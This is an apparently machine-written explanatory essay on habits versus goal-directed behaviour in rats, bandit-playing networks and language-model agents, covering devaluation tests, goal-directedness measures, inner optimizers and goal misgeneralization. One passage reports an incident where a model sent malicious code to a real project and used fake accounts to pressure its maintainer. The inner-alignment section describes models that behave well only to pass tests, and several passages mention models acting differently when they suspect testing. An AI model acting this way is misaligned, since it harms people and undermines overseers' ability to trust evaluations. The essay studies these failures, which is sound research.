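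Habits are even harder to produce in people, and de Wit and colleagues failed in all five of their attempts. In one, participants pressed a pedal to avoid an electric shock, and the researchers then disconnected the electrode on one wrist. Participants who had practised for 99 trials were no more likely to keep pressing the pedal for that wrist than those who had practised for 6.

Some behaviour that looks habitual may only show that the devaluation test failed. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, point out that people who have eaten their fill of a snack may still want to earn more for later. The study used money instead, and devalued one outcome by making it cost the participant money. Three days of training had no more effect than one. The participants who kept responding tended to be those for whom the devaluation had worked less well,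 and some had misunderstood the instructions. These participants seem to have been pursuing an outcome they still valued.

### What each kind of control predicts

Suppose pressing a lever brings food half the time, and the food is worth 1. A goal-directed animal works out the value of pressing from its possible outcomes:

V(press) = Σ P(o | press) u(o)

Here P(o | press) is the probability of outcome o and u(o) is what that outcome is currently worth, which gives V = 0.5. A habit learner might reach the same number by adjusting a stored value after every press, using the bandit task's learning formula, v ← v + α(r − v). If poison then makes the food worth −1, the first animal can recalculate V as −0.5 without touching the lever, but the habit learner's stored value is still 0.5. If pressing produced the poisoned food again and α were 0.1, the stored value would take about seven presses on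 average to fall below zero.

Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive representations*, describe this as a trade-off between efficiency and flexibility. They also discuss an intermediate method, the successor representation, which stores how often the agent can expect to visit each future state but keeps the rewards of those states separate:

V(s) = Σ M(s, s′) R(s′)

M(s, s′) is the expected number of future visits to s′ starting from s, with later visits counting for less, and R(s′) is the reward there. If R changes, V changes immediately, but if the effects of an action change, the stored M is out of date and the agent has to relearn it. Passing a devaluation test therefore doesn't show that an agent plans, because an agent of this kind could pass and still be slow to adjust when its actions stopped working.

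| What controls the action | The outcome loses its value, and none arrives during the test | Free outcomes make the action pointless | The action produces the devalued outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed cue-to-response rule | Continues | Continues | Continues |
| A habit | Continues | Continues, or declines slowly | Declines gradually |
| A goal | Declines at once | Declines once the animal detects the change | Declines at once |

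The last column separates a habit, which its consequences can reshape, from a fixed rule such as *Daphnia*'s.

### Agents as systems that would adapt

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses the same idea to define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would not change if the pipe were wider.

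The main example is a mouse standing on ice between two squares. It reaches the square it chooses with probability 0.75, and otherwise slips to the opposite one. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Going right therefore gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 0.7, and going left gets it with probability 0.3. If the ice changes so that the mouse usually slips, these numbers swap, and a mouse that knows about the change will go left.

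The same method can show what the mouse wants for its own sake. Suppose the experimenters deliver the cheese regardless of where the mouse ends up. If the mouse then stops adjusting to the ice, its position mattered only as a means of getting cheese. The two rat tests also fit this scheme, since pressing leads to food and food leads to something good for the rat. Contingency degradation changes the first link, and devaluation changes the second.

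But this definition is broader than the psychologists' idea of goal-directed action. Kenton and colleagues allow the mouse to learn about a change through repeated trials. A habit learner would also adapt eventually if it kept receiving new rewards, so it would count as an agent even though it fails the devaluation test.

Kenton and colleagues apply their definition of an agent to a thermostat by imagining that someone rewires the heater to cool the room. The installed thermostat would keep switching it on in the cold, but designers who knew about the rewiring would have built a different thermostat. The thermostat therefore counts as an agent only together with the process that created it. Similarly, they consider the training process in reinforcement learning an agent because it would produce a different policy in a different environment. They don't, in general, consider the frozen policy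 an agent, because it generally won't adapt.

### Which part of the bandit system adapts

The bandit network seems to be an exception, because it adapts even though its weights are frozen. If the left arm is better on one machine and the right arm on another, it settles on the better arm of each.

For Kenton and colleagues, a policy is the rule that takes the information available at a decision and returns an action. Whether the network's *policy* has changed depends on whether that information includes the earlier pulls. If it includes all of them, the network followed the same rule, z = G(h), on both machines but received different histories. If we instead count the earlier pulls as the experience from which the network arrived at its present rule, then by pull 100 that rule was "pull left" on one machine and "pull right" on the other.

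The second description is more consistent with how we treat animals. A rat's behaviour over its whole life is also a fixed function of its history, but researchers running a devaluation test don't treat a month of lever training as a single input. Under the second description, the frozen network together with its memory is an agent with respect to changes in the payout probabilities.

The frozen network isn't an agent with respect to every change. If a machine displayed a 1 whenever the player lost a point and a 0 whenever the player gained one, the frozen network would presumably settle on the arm that displayed more 1s, and so lose as many points as possible. Further training would produce a network that preferred the other arm. The network doesn't adapt to this change without training, so only the network and the training process together count as an agent. The same is true of Lange and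 Sprekeler's networks that always took the safe arm, since no result within an episode could have changed what they did.

This matters because a system's adaptation shows only the target of whatever does the adapting. If the network adjusts to a new machine while its weights are frozen, that is evidence that its own activity is directed at getting more 1s, whereas an adjustment made by retraining is evidence about the base objective. Kenton and colleagues accept that their results depend on which variables the investigator includes and how finely the investigator divides them. Whether the bandit network counts as an agent likewise depends on which change we have in mind and whether the weights may move.

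The reversed display also shows why nobody could run a standard devaluation test on the original network. Its input cannot convey that a payout has lost its value. A suitable machine would pay red tokens from one arm and blue tokens from the other. The network would first learn which arm paid which colour, and then, in a separate phase without any pulls, learn that red tokens had become worthless. The test would be which arm it chose first after that. The sequence would have to be new to the network, because training on many such sequences could build in a fixed rule for handling them.

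### A useless key

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that resembles contingency degradation. The researchers gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI, a text map of a small grid and asked it to reach a goal square one move at a time. In one version, a locked door blocked the way and the model had to fetch a key. It fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. In another version, the researchers removed the door, so the key did nothing. The model still collected the key in 17% of runs.

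The model mostly responded to the change, since it left the useless key alone in 83% of runs. Only about 3% of its moves did not follow a shortest route to the goal, and 75% of those were toward the key. In a third version, two equally short paths led to the goal, and one had a key on it. The model collected that key in 67.3% of runs and reached the goal slightly less often than in matching grids with no key.

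Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model associates keys with progress because of its training text, and that this association sometimes competes with the goal in the prompt. The arms labelled "Highest" and "Lowest" misled language models in a similar way. But this is not quite a test for habit, because the researchers had not trained the model to fetch keys in these grids and so could not compare brief training with long training. A model that collected the key in case it became useful later might also behave this way.

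The researchers then probed what the model represented. A nonlinear probe recovered the contents of the grid squares with roughly 70% accuracy, and its best guesses for the positions of the agent and the goal were less than two squares off on average. The researchers worked out the best moves for the grid as the probe had decoded it. Of the model's moves that were wrong in the real grid, 57.9% on average were right in the decoded one. This suggests that some errors came from an inaccurate representation of the grid rather than a failure to pursue the goal. But there are only four possible moves, and often two are equally good, so many wrong moves would be right in an inaccurate decoded grid by chance. Overall, the model's moves also matched the best moves for the real grid more often than those for the decoded one.

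The researchers trained another probe to predict the model's next ten moves from its activations. It got the first move right 41.5% of the time before the model had written out its reasoning and 66.5% afterwards, compared with 25% for guessing. Before the reasoning, it got all five of the first moves right in 7.3% of cases, compared with 0.1% for guessing. So the activations carried some information about later moves, but there is only weak evidence that the model used it. Copying in activations from altered grids changed the model's choices only when the researchers copied them in all layers at once. Edits to the Sokoban network's decoded plans had a much more specific effect.

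### Running a devaluation test on a language model

*When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) describes how to run a proper devaluation test on an AI agent, using compulsive behaviour as its example. People with obsessive-compulsive disorder kept responding for devalued outcomes more than healthy participants did, and psychologists disagree about whether the cause is excessive habit or weak goal-directed control.

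In the proposed experiment, an agent earns rewards for its responses to cues. One of two identical copies trains briefly and the other trains for much longer. The researchers then devalue an outcome, either by telling the agent about the change or by setting the outcome's reward to zero in a separate phase, and test both copies without feedback. If habit causes an agent to keep responding for the devalued outcome, only the copy with long training should do so, and it should still represent which response earns which outcome. If the cause is weak goal-directed control, both copies should keep responding and should represent the outcomes poorly.

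Schulz and Scheuber warn that behaviour alone reveals little here, because an agent can solve such simple tasks in many ways. Language models pose a further problem because their training text includes descriptions of habits and of how people behave in psychology experiments. A model could therefore continue responding because that is what the text leads it to predict. One check is to describe the training history to an untrained copy. If this copy behaves like the trained one, the experiment can't distinguish an effect of training from an effect of reading about it. Schulz and Scheuber also propose asking models from other developers to forecast the result, because a result those models can predict from text is poor evidence of a habit.

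The most informative test in the design is to silence the pathway that links a cue directly to a response. The agent should then become sensitive to the outcome's value again under the habit account, but not under the other account. The prompt is the same in both conditions, so it can't explain a difference between them. But researchers must first separate the pathway for habits from the one for goals, and a network may not have separate pathways.

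### An attack that continued

A safety incident shows how hard it is to interpret behaviour that doesn't change. During a test in July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 sent malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The UK AI Security Institute, which ran the test, said that nobody was harmed. It later replayed the scenario and published the results in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026). Telling the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the test did not make attacks less frequent. When the institute asked it separately, the model often said that an attack would be harmful.

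This looks like a failed devaluation test. The model could apparently identify the outcome as bad but kept producing it, as we'd expect if something about the situation triggered the attack. But to call this a habit, we would need evidence that training had rewarded attacks in similar situations, and ideally a comparison between copies with more and less of that training.

The model may instead have been pursuing a goal that the new information did not change. If it was trying to complete its assigned task and gave little weight to harming others, learning that the target was a real person did not devalue the outcome it sought. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues found the same problem with people who still wanted the food. In that case the behaviour was goal-directed, which would be more worrying than a habit because the model might find another way to reach its goal if someone blocked this one.

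It's also possible that the model did not believe what it was told. Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays and more often said that they were being tested. They may be better behaved, or more careful when they suspect a test. Or perhaps the older model knew that the attack was harmful but didn't use this knowledge while working. Balleine and colleagues' rats had become ill after drinking sugar water, but they still performed the first action in the sequence until they tasted the sugar water again. A direct question about harm might lead the model to use this knowledge when a line in a long set of instructions does not.

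A better test would make the attack useless for the task. For example, the instructions could say that control of the software project no longer counts toward success. If the attacks stopped, the model had probably been attacking to succeed at the task. If they continued at the same rate, a habit would be more likely, provided the model had understood and believed the instructions.

### Measuring goal-directedness

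In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) propose a numerical score based on Daniel Dennett's idea that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict it. The score measures how much better we predict the system's behaviour when we assume it is pursuing a given goal than when we assume it is acting at random.

Their simplest example is another mouse, which sees cheese on its left or right and moves toward it with probability 0.8. If cheese is worth 1 and no cheese is worth −1, the mouse can be modelled as choosing action d with probability proportional to

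exp(β E[U | d])

where E[U | d] is the expected value of the action. When β is 0 the choice is random, and as β grows the mouse chooses the better action more reliably. The best fit here is β = log 2, which gives a probability of 2/(2 + ½), or 0.8. The score is the average log probability under this model minus the average under random choice:

(0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2) − log 0.5 = −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19

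A mouse that always went toward the cheese and one that always went away from it would both get the maximum of 0.69, because the measure does not distinguish seeking an outcome from avoiding it.

If we treat each pull of a two-armed bandit as a separate choice between a better and a worse arm, we can score the bandit players too. When the arms' reward probabilities are 0.75 and 0.25, win-stay, lose-shift chooses the better arm on 75% of pulls and scores 0.13 per pull. A player that chose the better arm 95% of the time would score 0.49, whether it planned, followed a habit or used a lookup table.

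In one experiment, MacDermott and colleagues programmed an agent's goal as a region of one to four squares on a grid. As the region grew, the agent's score for that goal fell, because reaching a larger region is easier and therefore weaker evidence of aiming at it. The researchers also searched for the goal that best predicted the agent's behaviour, and the score for that goal stayed high. The agent always went to the nearest squares in the region, so the measure gave strong evidence for a goal of reaching only those squares, which is narrower than the goal the agent had been optimized to reach.

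Means and ends are also hard to separate this way. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if an agent can affect a goal only through some intermediate step, it will appear at least as goal-directed toward the step as toward the goal. For example, a mouse that can get cheese only by reaching a certain square seems at least as interested in the square as in the cheese. We could distinguish the two by making the cheese independent of the mouse's position, but not by scoring the mouse's undisturbed behaviour.

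The score also depends on which variables the goals concern. If goals can concern a system's own actions, any system that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the maximum score, because we can define a utility of 1 for doing what its policy does and 0 for anything else. A rat that presses a lever for poisoned food would then count as an excellent maximizer of lever presses. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by measuring goals over other variables, such as the squares an agent visits. They say that scoring a language model on the text it produces wouldn't be very insightful.

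Behaviour therefore never identifies a single goal unless we restrict the candidates, but experiments can eliminate some of them. Arghal and colleagues cite a theoretical result by Amin and Singh that an observer who can design new environments can, in principle, identify an agent's goal. This requires the agent to maximize its utility perfectly, see everything relevant and generalize flawlessly to each new environment. Otherwise, an agent that fails in a new maze may have a different goal or may just be unable to find its way. Arghal and colleagues doubt that language models meet these conditions.

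Even a good experiment doesn't rule out every candidate objective. Adams and Dickinson's result is hard to reconcile with the idea that their rats wanted only to press the lever. But it doesn't show whether they wanted food that tasted good or food that was safe to eat, because an aversion makes food both taste bad and seem unsafe.

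## When an objective belongs to the network

A rat's liking for sugar belongs to the rat, even though natural selection put it there. It's less clear whether the bandit network has an objective of its own. Training made it respond to payouts, and the payouts come from outside the network. Even if everything the network does is directed at getting more 1s, someone could argue that the objective belongs to the training process, or to whoever supplies the 1s.

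### Four sources of an objective

The base objective, which for the bandit network was total payout, explains why the network has its weights. A standard stored in the weights is whatever makes the frozen network treat one result as better than another, like the internal standard that instrumental learning requires. The reward signal in the bandit network's input is the 1 or 0 that arrives after each pull. A goal can also come from the prompt, as when researchers told a language model to reduce a simulation's error.

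In the bandit network's training, the base objective and the reward signal always agreed, so a standard that favoured one also favoured the other. Animals receive no reward signal from outside. Sugar, for example, is only a chemical until a rat's nervous system responds to it. In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) argue that an animal always generates its reward signals internally, for example in its dopamine system. By the same reasoning, the 1 in the bandit network's input is more like the taste of sugar than like a reward.

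### A bandit with a misleading light

Suppose researchers retrained the bandit network with one extra input, a light that comes on after every pull that pays 1 and stays off after every pull that pays 0. Suppose they then froze the weights and tested the network on machines where the light no longer matches the payout. The left arm pays on 80% of pulls but triggers the light on only 20%, and the reverse is true of the right arm.

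If the network settled on the left arm, its choices would be following the payouts. This would fit both the base objective and an objective of receiving as many 1s as possible on that input. A display that showed a 1 for every lost point would distinguish between the two objectives.

If the network settled on the right arm, it would be following the light, even though its input showed that the right arm rarely paid out. The base objective would no longer describe what the network was doing. Training would not have malfunctioned, though, because following the light had earned exactly the same reward as following the payouts, just as going to red things and going to doors had in the maze.

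The network might also show no preference. If it added the two signals, each arm would be worth 0.8 + 0.2 = 1. The researchers could check this with machines whose arms pay equally often but light up at different rates. If the network chose haphazardly on those machines too, and on machines where only the payouts differed, its ability to adapt had probably failed to carry over, so the researchers would learn nothing about its target from the test.

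The test would be more informative if the light had matched the payout on only 90% of training pulls. The best player would then ignore the light, because it would be a noisy copy of the payout, which the network already receives. A network that followed the light anyway would have earned less than it could have throughout training, and its standard would differ from the base objective even on the training machines.

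The researchers should repeat the test on many networks that differ only in their starting values, as Lange and Sprekeler did with their 1,000 networks. If some followed the payouts and others followed the light, the difference would have to come from their weights, because the base objective and the input would be the same for every network. This would be good evidence that the standard belongs to the network, since nobody could tell from a description of the training which standard a particular network used.

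### Creatures that inherit a standard

The closest parallel in biology is a reward system that evolves over generations and then trains an animal's behaviour within its lifetime. David Ackley and Michael Littman built a simulated version in 1991, which *Genetic Algorithms and Artificial Life* (Mitchell and Forrest, 1993) describes. Simulated creatures move around a grid that contains food, predators and hiding places. Each creature has two neural networks. The evaluation network turns what the creature senses into a number that rates its situation, and the action network chooses which neighbouring square to move to.

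A creature inherits the weights of its evaluation network and keeps them for life. It also inherits starting weights for its action network, but learning changes these. The learning signal is the change in the creature's own evaluation from one step to the next:

r = Eₜ − Eₜ₋₁

A positive r makes the last action more likely in similar situations, and a negative r makes it less likely. Suppose a creature steps toward a plant and its evaluation rises from 0.4 to 0.6. Then r is 0.2, and the creature learns to approach plants. A mutant whose evaluation fell from 0.6 to 0.4 on the same step would learn to avoid them, and would probably starve. Creatures that ate enough could reproduce, passing on their genes with some mutations, without anyone having written a fitness function.

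In Ackley and Littman's experiment, populations that could both learn and evolve survived longest, those that could only learn came close, and those that could only evolve were far behind. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026), in *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the original work included no statistical tests and did not specify the learning rates. They rebuilt the world and ran 4,000 trials of each type, stopping any trial that reached 2,000 steps. Populations with both learning and evolution survived for 1,075 steps on average, compared with 1,015 for learning alone, 837 for evolution alone, and 864 for creatures that moved at random.

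This confirms that learning helped, but inheritance added only about 60 steps to what learning achieved. The short trials left little time for evolution, so they are a weak test of how much an evolved standard helps.

The original experiment also showed that a standard can lose its importance. Early in a run, the genes that made nearness to food count as good varied little across the population, while the starting weights of the action network varied more. Later the pattern reversed. Ackley and Littman proposed that creatures at first needed the standard to learn to approach food, but that once they inherited this behaviour directly, mutations in the standard did less harm. Mitchell and Forrest caution that nobody had fully analysed this effect or measured its strength. If the explanation is right, a creature can carry an objective in its genes that has little to do with its present behaviour.

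The evaluation network affects behaviour only by training the action network, so a creature that stopped learning would behave the same without it. The critic in the Sokoban network is similar, but its influence ends when training does, while the evaluation network keeps working throughout the creature's life.

### Why the best reward can differ from fitness

Singh and colleagues asked which inherited reward natural selection should favour. For a given learning agent, they defined the optimal reward function as

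r* = argmaxᵣ E[F(h)]

where h is the agent's whole history when it learns from reward function r, F(h) is the fitness it achieves, and the average runs over the environments it might be born into. A natural guess is that r* simply rewards whatever increases fitness.

In their first experiment, an agent lived for 75,000 steps on a 6 by 6 grid with food in one corner and water in another. The locations varied from one lifetime to the next. Eating raised fitness by 1. Drinking didn't raise it, but a thirsty agent could not eat. After a drink, the agent had a 1-in-10 chance of becoming thirsty again at each step. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions, each giving a value to every combination of hunger and thirst.

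The best reward function penalized thirst. A hungry agent received −0.05 if it was also thirsty and −0.01 if it wasn't. Every function that did better than the best purely fitness-based one included some penalty for thirst. But some functions rewarded not being thirsty so much that the agent didn't eat often enough.

With enough time, the agent could have learned the value of water just from eating, because drinking makes eating possible. With a penalty for thirst, it doesn't have to discover this in every lifetime. More generally, a designer's goals and an agent's goals may need to differ when the agent has limited computing power, according to a research grant summary on Grantome.

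The second experiment replaced the food and water with two boxes. A closed box contained food, which escaped unless the agent ate it immediately after opening the box. In one version, there was no food for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life. The best of 54,000 reward functions made opening a box rewarding in itself. The agent therefore spent the first half of its life opening empty boxes and was ready to eat as soon as food appeared. At that point, an agent with the best fitness-based reward still had to learn that boxes led to food.

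Selection for fitness produced an agent whose reward differed from fitness, and this difference made the agent fitter. In the experiments, water was equally useful in every environment, so its value could be built into the inherited reward function, but each agent had to learn where the water was. The bandit network may divide its task in a similar way, with the value of payouts stored in its weights and which arm is better stored in its activations.

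The parallel is limited because Singh and colleagues wrote the learning algorithm by hand and gave it a separate reward function, while training a network end to end need not produce any such part. *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* objects more broadly. It predicts that engineers will write both the learning algorithm and the reward function of advanced AI, so that the code will correspond to the genome and training to learning within a lifetime. The base objective would then be like an animal's innate reward, and anything the network came to value would be like a learned preference.

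That description suits a network that only carries out what it learned in training. Evolution is a better analogy for the bandit network, because that network keeps adapting after training. In either case, the system's standard can differ from the one that shaped it. *Reward Function Design* notes that planning systems generally score plans by a learned estimate of value rather than the true reward. Training brings the estimate close to the reward, but the two diverge in unfamiliar conditions.

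### Dretske on learning

Philosophers have proposed several ways in which a system's history could make its goals or representations its own. Dretske (2004), in *Psychological vs. Biological Explanations of Behavior*, distinguishes triggering causes from structuring causes. Moving a computer mouse triggers the cursor's movement. The hardware and programming are structuring causes because they explain why moving the mouse has that effect. For Dretske, what an internal state represents can be a structuring cause of behaviour.

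*Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Butlin, 2022) explains Dretske's view using a bird that learns to eat red pellets. The bird's visual system enters a certain state when red pellets are in view. If the pellets taste good, learning connects this state to pecking, partly because the state correlates with red pellets. The state then functions as the bird's belief that a pellet is in front of it.

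The scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer, must also contain something that tracks the season. But evolution connected that tracker to the colour change, so Dretske wouldn't say that thought controls the plant's behaviour. Daniel Dennett objected that it isn't clear why learning should count when evolution or design could set up the same connection. Butlin suggests that learning makes an agent partly independent of the information its designers had.

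To apply this view to in-context adaptation, suppose each bandit machine showed a colour before every pull. On the first machine, red means the left arm will pay and blue means the right arm will, and on the next machine the colours may be reversed. A network with frozen weights could learn the rule for each machine. On the first, its internal state for red would come to produce left pulls because pulling left on red had paid. This would satisfy Dretske's conditions, provided that a change in activations counts as learning.

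The connection disappears when the memory is reset, but the conditions don't set a minimum duration. Similarly, swapping the buttons in a mouse's settings changes what a click does, even if the change lasts only until the computer restarts.

The network acquires something more like a belief than a goal this way. Within the episode, it learns that red means left, but it doesn't learn to value payouts. The bird didn't learn to like palatable food either. On Dretske's account, the adaptation can therefore belong to the network, but that doesn't settle where the network's objective came from.

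### Millikan on selection

Ruth Millikan's *Explanation in Biopsychology* treats psychological categories such as belief and desire as functions in the biologist's sense, which depend on evolutionary history and not on current dispositions. A heart's function is to pump blood because selection preserved hearts for doing so, and a failing heart still has that function.

Butlin, following the philosopher Nicholas Shea, extends this kind of account to learning from feedback, since training also preserves whatever has the right effects. The function of the bandit network's memory of payouts would then be to help raise the total payout. A particular memory can have this function even though it lasts for only one episode, because training selected the mechanism that produces such memories.

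Functions are a poor guide to a network's own objective, however. On an account like Millikan's, the function of the agent's navigation in the red-door maze would arguably be to reach doors, and an agent that headed for a red object instead would be malfunctioning. Hubinger and colleagues would call reaching doors the agent's purpose and the red object its goal. To predict where the agent will go next, we need to know its current dispositions, which Millikan deliberately sets aside.

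### Butlin on goals

Butlin argues that the heart has a function but no goal, and that a whole system has goals only if it has learned to produce some of its outputs selectively. That learning must be sensitive to how outputs affect later inputs and, through them, later reward. An image classifier fails this condition because its training only compares each label with the correct one. A program that learns to play Atari games by reinforcement learning meets it, because it learns to make moves that earn nothing immediately but lead to higher scores later.

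Butlin says that systems for solving bandit problems are not generally agents, because pulling an arm doesn't change the machine. But the network that Wang and colleagues trained on eleven arms seems to meet Butlin's conditions. It used its first pull to gain information, which changed the network's information about the machine though not the machine itself, and training rewarded the total over the whole episode. Freezing the weights makes no difference on Butlin's view, whereas Kenton and colleagues generally don't count a frozen policy as an agent.

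On this account, whether a system is an agent depends heavily on its history. Butlin holds that a system trained to imitate an agent is not itself an agent. Duan and colleagues' bandit network trained by reinforcement learning would therefore have a goal, but the one trained to imitate the Gittins index would not. Butlin similarly accepts that an exact replica of an adult human that formed by chance in a swamp would not immediately be an agent.

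That may be defensible as a theory of agency, but it can't determine how a network will behave, because two networks with identical weights respond identically to the same inputs, however they got those weights. Their history is useful evidence only while we can't read the weights well enough to predict behaviour. Butlin also says the account isn't meant to separate goal-directed actions from habits, so a rat that presses a lever out of habit could still have a goal in this sense.

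Butlin concluded in 2022 that language models trained only to predict the next word are not agents, because their outputs do not affect their later inputs during training. Such a model can adapt to payouts in its prompt, but training never selected this adaptation for raising payouts. The conclusion does not extend to the many language models that developers now also train by reinforcement learning on multi-step tasks.

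### Predictions and outcomes

The attention layer that carries out a gradient step reduces its squared error on the examples in its context. We could call this optimization and still deny that the layer has any goal about the world, because its outputs don't change the examples and it doesn't choose those outputs for their effects. Most concern about inner optimizers is about systems that choose outputs for their effects.

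The layer also has no separate objective that could be removed and replaced, because the squared error is part of its calculation. For an input x with answer y, a step of gradient descent on the squared error changes W in proportion to (y − Wx)x. A step on the absolute error, |y − Wx|, changes it in proportion to sign(y − Wx)x. If W is 0 and x is 1, the squared-error step is five times as large for an answer of 10 as for an answer of 2, while the absolute-error step is the same size for both. A linear-attention layer can compute the squared-error step because it only has to multiply and add, but no setting of its weights would make it compute the absolute-error step for every example.

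The reply to this objection is that similar machinery could be used to pursue an objective about outcomes, because a good predictor already has much of what a planner needs. Butlin imagines a chatbot that can predict how a user would respond to each thing it might write. If it could also evaluate the resulting conversations and use those evaluations to choose what to write, it would be selecting outputs for their effects.

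This addition can be very small. In the two-armed bandit, a network that pursued payouts and one that avoided them could use the same estimates and differ only in which arm they picked.

Even prediction error becomes an objective about the world if it determines which actions a system takes. For an arm that pays with probability p, the best possible forecast has an average squared error of p(1 − p), which is 0.24 for an arm that pays 60% of the time and 0.09 for one that pays 10%. A network that chose between these two arms to keep its prediction error low would settle on the 10% arm.

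The reply establishes that training could produce an inner optimizer with an objective about outcomes. The regression experiments make this somewhat more plausible because they show that training can build a step of optimization into a network. But they are not evidence that any network uses such a step to choose between outcomes.

### Marks of ownership

Four properties could mark an objective as the network's own: the network stores it, uses it to choose, could keep it even where it differs from the base objective, and has it across different prompts or episodes. The table applies these properties to cases discussed earlier.

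| Candidate objective | Stored in the network | Used to choose | Could diverge from the base objective | Stable across prompts or episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bandit network's preference for 1s | Yes, in some form | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The simulated creature's inherited evaluations | Yes | Only by training its actions | Yes | Yes |
| The chess network's estimate of winning | Yes | Not reliably | Yes | Yes |
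| The attention layer's error reduction | Yes | For predictions only | Yes | Yes |
| A goal stated in a prompt | No | Yes | Yes | No |

Every candidate could diverge from the base objective, so the possibility of divergence doesn't distinguish them. Actual divergence can't be a requirement either, since a perfectly aligned network would then have no objective of its own. Divergence is more useful as evidence, which a test like the misleading light could provide.

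It matters more whether the network both stores the objective and uses it to choose what it does. The chess network did not reliably choose moves by its own estimate of its chance of winning, so knowing an objective that a network stores may not tell us what it will do. A goal in a prompt can guide every choice a language model makes, but the network does not store that goal and would pursue a different one if the user changed the text.

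Stability across prompts is harder to apply, because a model that pursues whatever goal its prompt contains may still have a stable standard, that of following the prompt. That standard would be in the weights even though each goal came from a user. It could also differ from what training was meant to produce, for example if the model followed instructions in a web page it was reading as readily as instructions from its user.

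A habit can have all four properties. A rat's habit of pressing a lever is stored in the rat, controls the rat's behaviour, can persist when it no longer helps the rat survive, and may last for months. The language model that sometimes fetched a useless key may have had a similar tendency stored in its weights. The bandit network's preference for 1s belongs to the network at least as much as a habit belongs to a rat, but only tests like devaluation could show whether the preference is more than a habit.

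## What each answer implies for inner alignment arguments

The bandit network's preference for 1s is harmless, whoever it belongs to. The worry is that a much more capable network might have an objective that differs from its base objective, and act on it. The argument for this worry, which Hubinger and colleagues set out most fully, has four premises:

1. Training can produce inner optimizers.
2. Training data underdetermine their objectives, because several different objectives would earn the same reward.
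3. In new conditions, a network's competence can persist while its objective diverges from the base objective.
4. An optimizer that understands its training could behave well for instrumental reasons, because good behaviour serves some other goal.

If the first three premises are true, a capable system may pursue the wrong goal once conditions change. If the fourth is also true, such a system might pass its developers' tests.

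### Why training might produce optimizers and leave their objectives open

Hubinger and colleagues offer a simple model of when training would favour an inner optimizer. They measure optimization in bits, where each bit halves the set of remaining options. Training can spend P bits in total, and the network will face N kinds of situation, each of which needs a different policy. It costs f(x) bits to build a network that can do x bits of optimizing for itself, and training divides what is left among the situations. Each situation then gets

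(P − f(x))/N + x

bits. Suppose P is 1,000 and f(x) is 100x, so x can be at most 10. With 10 kinds of situation, a network that does no optimizing of its own gets 100 bits for each, while one that does as much as possible gets only 10. With 1,000 kinds, the non-optimizing network gets 1 bit for each and the optimizing one still gets 10.

The model assumes that training on one kind of situation doesn't help a network with any other, which is rarely true. Its conclusion is still plausible, and the Sokoban network gives it some support, since that network trained on a huge variety of levels and learned to search for paths. Limits on computing time make learned search less likely, because a network can usually apply a ready-made rule faster than it can search.

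Training may leave an optimizer's objective undetermined. Suppose pressing a button turns a lamp on ten seconds later, nothing else turns it on, and training rewards the network when the lamp is lit. A network that maximizes button presses will behave exactly like one that maximizes light. Training selects networks by their behaviour, so it does not distinguish between these two, even though an observer could infer from the timing of the reward that it depends on the lamp.

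Training may favour the wrong objective if it is easier to pursue. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly reduces its chances of reproducing twenty years later, while a child who dislikes pain can skip this calculation. Similarly, simulated agents that inherited a penalty for thirst did not have to discover the value of water.

Developers can try to rule out wrong objectives by training in situations where those objectives would lead to different behaviour from the intended one. This gets harder as the intended objective gets more complex. If the intended objective takes 20 bits to write down, there are about a million shorter descriptions that training might reach first, and if it takes 30, there are about a billion. Many of these would fail immediately, so the figures are an upper limit on how many alternatives developers would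 have to exclude.

### A rule that misfires and a goal that misgeneralizes

In an evolutionary trap, a cue that used to lead an animal to a good result leads it to a bad one because conditions have changed. In Western Australia, the biologists Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz saw male jewel beetles trying to mate with discarded beer bottles. The glass was brown and shiny, with small bumps near the base, and resembled a female's wing cases. The males' rule for recognizing a mate had worked well while nothing else in the landscape looked like a female. The shell-growing animal that hatched where every cue was reversed was in the same kind of trap.

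In goal misgeneralization, a similar failure, a trained agent keeps its abilities in new conditions but pursues the wrong goal. The best-known demonstration uses CoinRun, a simple video game from *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). The player starts at the left end of a level and has to get past deadly obstacles, some fixed and some moving, to reach a coin at the right end. The coin is the only source of reward.

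In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels with a coin, worth 10 points, in its usual place, then tested them on levels with the coin in random places. The agents still made their way skilfully to the right end but generally ignored the coin. In training, going right had earned as much as going to the coin, just as going to red things and going to doors had earned the same in the maze.

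An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it sometimes. *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment with 100,000 training levels, and the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of test levels. A program that moved right at random, sometimes jumping, got it in 55.50%. The trained agent's small advantage may come only from learning to avoid monsters and lava. In the original experiment, though, agents missed the coin less often than an agent that couldn't see it would have, so the coin may have attracted them slightly.

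When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in just 2% of training levels, the agents did much better at going to it. The incentive to do so was tiny. If an agent that always went right happened to hit half of the randomly placed coins, it would lose only

0.02 × 0.5 × 10 = 0.1

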